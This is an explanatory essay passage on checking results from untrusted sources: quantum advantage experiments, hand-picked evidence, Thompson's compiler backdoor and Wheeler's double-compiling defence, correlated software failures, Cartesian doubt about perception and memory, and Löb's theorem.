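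These figures assume that the server either runs a circuit honestly on a quantum computer or simulates it with the best methods the client knows. A server that reached a high score within two seconds by another method would invalidate the result, and the researchers say their proof does not cover every possible strategy. If someone finds a faster exact simulation, the client can use it too, so a cheating server loses much of its advantage. A faster approximate method would help a cheating server more.

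### Circuits with checks built in

On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a sampling experiment with error checks built into its circuits. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presents it as a calculation beyond the reach of classical computers, with rigorous evidence that the result is reliable. The circuits consist mostly of Clifford gates, a restricted kind that classical computers can simulate easily. Extra qubits detect errors, and the experimenters keep only the runs in which no check fails. They measure the fidelity of the Clifford circuit directly, then add T gates to make the circuit hard to simulate. They add these gates only where they do not disturb the checks, so the measured fidelity still applies.

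The claim about classical computers did not last, because others soon calculated the exact probabilities for the first circuit of this type. The experimenters responded with a different arrangement of 64 qubits and 314 T gates. In November, Qiu and colleagues matched that too, using eight GPUs to produce the same number of samples in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer. The classical samples had a fidelity of at least 0.908, and the quantum computer's had a fidelity of at least 0.349.

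The checks were part of what made the circuit easier to simulate. A T gate can go only where the checks would miss a certain type of error. Good checks leave few such places, especially early in the circuit, and T gates near the end make the circuit only slightly harder to simulate. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers. Qiu and colleagues do not think that every checkable circuit must be easy to simulate, and they identify features that future designs could improve. The fidelity certificate still holds, but it requires trust in the experimenters, because someone who receives only the strings and the check results could have been given fabricated data.

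### Quantum Echoes

Google's 2025 Quantum Echoes experiment produces a number that any accurate quantum computer should reproduce by running the same circuit. A second machine cannot confirm a list of random strings this way, because it would produce a different list. In Quantum Echoes, the machine runs a random circuit forwards, disturbs a few qubits and runs the circuit backwards. Without the disturbance, the qubits would return to their starting state. The machine makes this round trip twice, with another operation in between, and then measures a single qubit. The number is the average result over many runs, and it shows how the disturbance spread.

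The hardest circuits used 65 qubits. Each took 2.1 hours to measure, while computing the same result on the Frontier supercomputer would take an estimated 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long. The accuracy at this size is also extrapolated, from circuits of 18 to 40 qubits. Google Quantum AI and collaborators compared measured and exact values for these smaller circuits and found that accuracy fell only slightly as the circuits grew. They projected a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 to 3 at 65 qubits, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88 to 0.94 between the measured and true values.

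By early December 2026 nobody appeared to have published a repeat on a different machine, so the main advantage of the design was still untested. Getting the same numbers from another manufacturer's machine would rule out most faults peculiar to Google's hardware. Agreement would be much less informative if a single untrusted supplier had provided both machines, because it could have given them the same classical approximation.

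Researchers had not refuted the claim that classical computers can't keep up, but they were making progress. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) found that a leading classical method fails on these circuits. But in November, *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (Liu, Quek and colleagues, 2026) presented a polynomial-time algorithm for the same quantity when the qubits form a line, whereas Google's form a two-dimensional grid. The algorithm works because the circuit's chaotic behaviour makes most of its possible histories cancel out. The researchers expect the same on a grid, but the number of histories that remain there grows too fast for their method. Whether another method could handle them was an open question.

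### From easy circuits to hard ones

Both of Google's 2019 claims extended a pattern from circuits that people could check to circuits that they couldn't. The predicted score held up, but the estimate that classical computers would need 10,000 years did not. The predicted score came from a theory of how errors combine, which had given the right figures for many different circuits and offered no reason to expect a sudden change just beyond the size that classical computers could simulate. The 10,000-year estimate came from the speed of existing algorithms, and no theory implied that better ones could not exist. Similarly, a record of successes supports a mathematical conjecture much better when a model explains why the successes should continue.

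Even with a well-supported theory of errors, extrapolating from easy circuits to hard ones requires assuming that the machine treats both alike. This is reasonable for equipment that physicists built and tested themselves. But a circuit with fewer qubits, or with a line of gates missing, is easy to recognise. A machine built to deceive could run those circuits properly and use a spoofer for the rest, and the extrapolation would then provide no evidence about the hard circuits.

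The client in the randomness experiment avoided this problem by choosing which circuits to check only after the server had answered all of them. The server could not have answered honestly only on the circuits that the client would check, so the 1,522 circuits it checked were a fair sample of the 30,010. The sample was still too small to detect a few bad answers, which is one reason the guarantee covers so few of the strings. The method also requires a client who can simulate any circuit in the set, so it cannot be used for circuits that would take 10^25 years to simulate.

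## How evidence can be manipulated, and what each defence assumes

In the randomness experiment, the server could not predict which circuits the client would check, but the client still had to trust the supercomputers that did the checking. Other defences against deception also depend on assumptions. A deceiver might control which cases people see, the tools they use to check them, their senses and memories, or even the rules by which they reason. A defence against one kind of control may not work against another.

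### Who chooses the cases

Suppose a sealed device gets 1% of all questions wrong. If testers draw 500 questions at random and can score every answer, the device has a chance of 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, of passing them all. A device that gets 0.1% of questions wrong has a 61% chance of passing, so 500 tests are not enough to rule out rare errors. A random sample is also evidence only about the questions it could have included, so a device whose errors are all on questions the testers can't score will pass every test.

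People often see examples that somebody else has chosen. Suppose a seller shows a buyer 20 questions that mathematicians have settled and that the device answered correctly. The buyer initially thinks the device is equally likely to be always right about such questions or right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the effect of the examples depends on how likely the buyer was to see 20 right answers in each case.

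| Who chose the 20 examples | Chance of 20 right answers if the device is always right | The same if it is right 90% of the time | Credence afterwards that it is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: a random draw | 1 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| The seller, who knew which answers were right | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The buyer thinks both equally likely | 1 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Hand-picked examples don't change the buyer's credence, because the seller could have found 20 right answers either way. A buyer who is unsure how the seller found the examples can't make up for this by asking for more. 200 random examples would raise the credence to almost 1, but 200 examples in the last row would still leave it below 0.67, because a seller with a long enough list can pick 200 right answers as easily as 20.

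Selected examples can still refute some hypotheses. If mathematicians had settled only 25 such questions, a device that guessed at random would have about a 0.2% chance of getting at least 20 right. Even a dishonest seller of such a device would probably have too few right answers to show. To reason this way, the buyer needs to know how many questions the seller had to choose from.

Testers can also select evidence without meaning to, by choosing a test after seeing what the device does well. Friedman thought a test of the Crystal Ball would be more convincing if people worked out the method before anyone had a device to try it on.

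A source can select arguments as well as examples. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagined a genie that answers questions only by pointing to evidence that any competent person can examine without trusting the genie. A reader, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, objected that people are poor judges of evidence. A plan for stopping climate change can sound good to people without working, and a hostile genie could choose such a plan. He suggested also asking whether any argument would convince people that the plan is bad. This helps only if the genie answers that question honestly or someone else looks for such arguments. Mathematics is less vulnerable because, as Aaronson noted, a full proof can be checked mechanically.

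### A tool that hides its own corruption

A mechanical check is only as good as the machinery. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the instructions that a computer runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a corrupt compiler can survive even if everyone reads all the source code:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
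2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it puts both changes back in.
3. Use the altered source code to build a new compiler, then restore the original source code.

The source code is now clean, but each new version of the compiler inherits both changes from the version that translated it. Random testing is also very unlikely to reveal the problem, because the compiler mistranslates only two programs. Thompson pointed out that the same trick would work in other tools that handle programs, and even in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

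Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a defence that uses a second compiler from a different origin. In the simplest case, the makers say that they built the suspect compiler by running it on its own source code. The check then works as follows:

1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result should do exactly what the source code specifies, although its instructions will differ from the suspect's because a different compiler produced them.
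2. Use this result to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it should be identical to the new one, because both were built from the same source code by compilers that do the same thing. Thompson's corrupt compiler would fail this comparison because it contains changes that the new one lacks. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including a large industrial one and one that was deliberately corrupted.

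A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read that code. The method also assumes that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input, and that the second compiler has no hidden changes that affect this translation. The second compiler can be slow, or even malicious in other ways.

### Checkers that fail together

The value of a second checker depends on how often it is wrong when the first is wrong. Suppose two checkers each accept one false proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will accept about one false proof in a million. If the second also accepts half of the false proofs that the first accepts, both will accept one in 2,000.

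*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification without discussing their work with each other. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a program they trusted.

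Of the 27 programs the students wrote, six never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the chance of this happening in a million tests would have been less than 1 in 5,000, even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused them the most trouble. The experiment would not have revealed a mistake shared by all 27 programs and the trusted one.

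Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot confirm that extremely reliable programs fail independently (*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*). If two programs each failed once in a billion runs, and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10^18 runs, which is too rare to measure.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed interest in writing many versions of a program, because language models have made this easy. Versions written by the same model may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did, so agreement among twenty of them could be much weaker evidence than it seems.

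Wheeler argued that Knight and Leveson's result does not undermine his method. Honest programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem, but two teams are extremely unlikely to write Thompson's attack by accident. The danger is that one attacker might corrupt both compilers. Two checkers can therefore be independent with respect to sabotage but not honest mistakes, or the other way round. Different people wrote the kernels that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a corrupt processor could in principle affect several of those kernels.

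The same applies to Friedman's hope that if rival groups of aliens each supplied a Crystal Ball and both balls passed the tests, people would know that the two could never disagree. If both groups had copied their answers from the same source, the balls would agree even where they were wrong.

### Altered perceptions

In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes supposed that a powerful being might deceive him about everything he perceived, and even make him go wrong whenever he added two and three. He thought he could still be certain that he existed, since he had to exist to be deceived. To recover his other beliefs, he argued that God exists and would not deceive him about what he understood clearly. Antoine Arnauld objected that this was circular, because Descartes relied on his clear understanding to prove that God exists.

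In *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*, Yudkowsky imagines putting two earplugs next to two others and finding three in total. Three also seems right when he pictures the sum in his head, and calculators and other people agree. His memory is the only evidence for four. He would conclude that a brain fault, or someone tampering with his mind, had altered his memories of arithmetic.

Yudkowsky argued that his belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is not blind faith, because it rests on the same kinds of evidence that could convince him that 2 + 2 = 3. But his story also shows how a good method can fail. Since 2 + 2 is 4, a deceiver in the story must have altered all the evidence except Yudkowsky's memory. By concluding that 2 + 2 = 3, Yudkowsky would be rejecting the only sound evidence he had left. Comparing different kinds of evidence protects people only if the deceiver can't control most of them.

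In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky concludes that even 2 + 2 = 4 deserves a credence slightly below 1, because he might have hallucinated or misremembered all his evidence. He takes 99.99% confidence to mean that he could make 10,000 equally confident statements and be wrong about once, and he doubts that he could do this for statements like "53 is prime". That seems too cautious for 53, since anyone can check it repeatedly in seconds by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. But it is reasonable to avoid a credence of exactly 1, because under Bayes' rule no evidence could lower it.

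In a story on an online forum, a man wonders whether someone alters his perception each time he looks at a certain proof, so that he never sees the mistake in it. He then realises that the theorem supports Bayes' rule, which he would need to decide how seriously to take this suspicion. A reader suggested finding a different proof, which would help if the deceiver could alter his perception of only one proof. The reader also suggested testing rival methods of reasoning by how well they predict events, but this requires the man to perceive correctly whether the predictions came true.

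### Whether proof is safer than observation

Someone who hallucinates a page containing a single valid proof step can still see that the step is valid, whereas someone who hallucinates an earplug is wrong about how many earplugs there are. But Williamson (2024), in *Is the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction Superficial?*, argues that long proofs lack this protection. If you learned that you had been hallucinating for half the time you spent checking one, you would no longer know that its steps fitted together. People also need written records for long proofs because their memories are not reliable enough.

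Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, defended the traditional view that a long proof can still give knowledge that does not rest on experience. On his account, memory simply keeps earlier results and their justification available. He later argued, in discussing the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, that people can rely on memory without using a premise about how reliable it is. If the mere possibility of a memory failure made such a premise necessary, all reasoning that takes time would need one. Burge called the right to rely on memory an "entitlement", which someone can have without being able to give reasons for it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Tyler Burge*).

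Burge originally said much the same about believing what other people tell us, but he later accepted that this always depends partly on perception. Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, had also rejected his original claim, but she thought her objection did not apply to memory.

Christensen and Kornblith (1997) object to Burge's account of memory in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*. Psychologists have found that people partly reconstruct their memories using their other beliefs. Christensen and Kornblith imagine two people, Sophie and Sam, who remember that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus but have forgotten how they learned it. Each still remembers it only because it fits with their other beliefs about Vikings, which Sophie got from an excellent course and Sam from a crank's book. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's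 belief is justified and Sam's is not. They conclude that the beliefs sustaining a memory affect what it can justify, and these beliefs often come from experience. Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, also uses psychology to argue against the broader view that memory preserves justification.

This objection is stronger for a theorem someone learned years ago than for a line they proved a minute ago, and Christensen and Kornblith do not claim that every remembered piece of mathematics depends on experience. The dispute is about what kind of justification a proof gives. Even if Burge is right, a deceiver who can alter what people remember can still make them believe they have a proof when they don't.

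A short proof that someone can take in all at once is therefore safer than an observation, because a deceiver could corrupt it only by interfering with the person's understanding. A long proof lacks this advantage, but in practice many people and programs can check it separately, so altering one person's perception is not enough.

### Rules that vouch for themselves

The deceiver might instead have tampered with the rules of reasoning, for example by slipping a false axiom into a formal system, T. Two theorems show why we cannot defend against this by asking for a proof in T that whatever T proves is true. The theorems apply to any system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, such as PA or ZF.

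Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, T cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. Let Prov(P) be the arithmetical statement that T proves P. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if Prov(P), then P", then T proves P itself.

The proof uses three facts:

- **A.** If T proves P, then T proves Prov(P), because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
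- **B.** T proves that if Prov(if P, then Q) and Prov(P), then Prov(Q).
- **C.** T proves that if Prov(P), then Prov(Prov(P)). This is fact A, proved within T.

It then goes as follows:

1. Assume that T proves "if Prov(P), then P".
2. Construct a statement L that refers to itself, so that T proves L is equivalent to "if Prov(L), then P". Gödel showed how to do this, using a relative of the diagonal argument.
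3. Working within T, suppose Prov(L). Since L implies "if Prov(L), then P", facts A and B give Prov(if Prov(L), then P). Fact C gives Prov(Prov(L)). By fact B, it follows that Prov(P), and the assumption in step 1 then gives P.
4. T has now proved "if Prov(L), then P". This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By fact A, T proves Prov(L). Together with step 4, this means that T proves P.

Suppose T could prove, for every P, that if T proves P then P is true. This would include the case where P is 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem T would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. A consistent system can therefore prove "if Prov(P), then P" only for statements it already proves. Gödel's theorem is the special case where P is 0 = 1, since "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" is another way to say that T is consistent.

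A system's proof of its own consistency would not distinguish a sound system from a sabotaged one, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. Even consistency would not guarantee soundness, because a consistent system can have a false axiom.

People can still have good reasons to rely on T despite the theorems. Those reasons can come from another system they already trust, as when ZF proves that PA is consistent, or from evidence that is not a proof, such as the failure of generations of mathematicians to find a contradiction in ZF.

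People also do not need to prove that a rule is sound before using it. In 1895 Lewis Carroll described a tortoise who accepts "A" and "if A, then B", but refuses to accept B until Achilles adds a premise that B follows from them. The tortoise then demands another premise to justify that step, and so on for ever. If every rule needed such a premise, no proof could be completed, even in a system that nobody had tampered with. As with Burge's account of memory, people can be justified in relying on a rule without a premise about it, though they should stop if they find evidence that it is faulty.

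### When to take deception seriously

Thompson's attack and Descartes' deceiver can both leave the evidence looking untouched, but only Thompson's attack gives someone a reason to check their compiler. One difference is how much effort the deception takes. Wheeler pointed out that one knowledgeable person could write Thompson's attack with a small amount of code and might gain control of a vast number of computers. The hard part is getting access to the compiler, which some people already have.

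A defence can work by making an attack harder and riskier. Someone who repeats Wheeler's check with several compilers forces the attacker to corrupt them all, and each corrupted compiler increases the risk of discovery. But if all the checks run on one computer, an attacker who controls that computer may not need to corrupt any of the compilers.

The effort a deception would take is a poor guide to its plausibility when nobody knows what the deceiver can do. Nobody knows whether Friedman's aliens could alter mathematicians' memories, so people can't dismiss the idea just because it would take a human attacker a lot of effort.

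It also matters how many of your beliefs the doubt affects. If a deceiver might be editing all your perceptions and memories, you have the same reason to doubt a theorem, its negation, and whatever led you to suspect a deceiver. This is a reason to keep every credence a little below 1, but not to favour one belief over another, and you could not test whether such a deceiver existed. By contrast, if you suspect that a seller chose the examples, most of your other beliefs are unaffected, and you can deal with the suspicion by drawing your own examples.

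Specific evidence can make an idle doubt serious. Suppose the man in the forum story found that his notes on one proof kept differing from what he remembered reading, while all his other notes matched his memory. Tampering with that proof would explain why only those notes differed, which the idea of a deceiver who might have altered everything does not. He would then have good reason to ask other people to read the proof.
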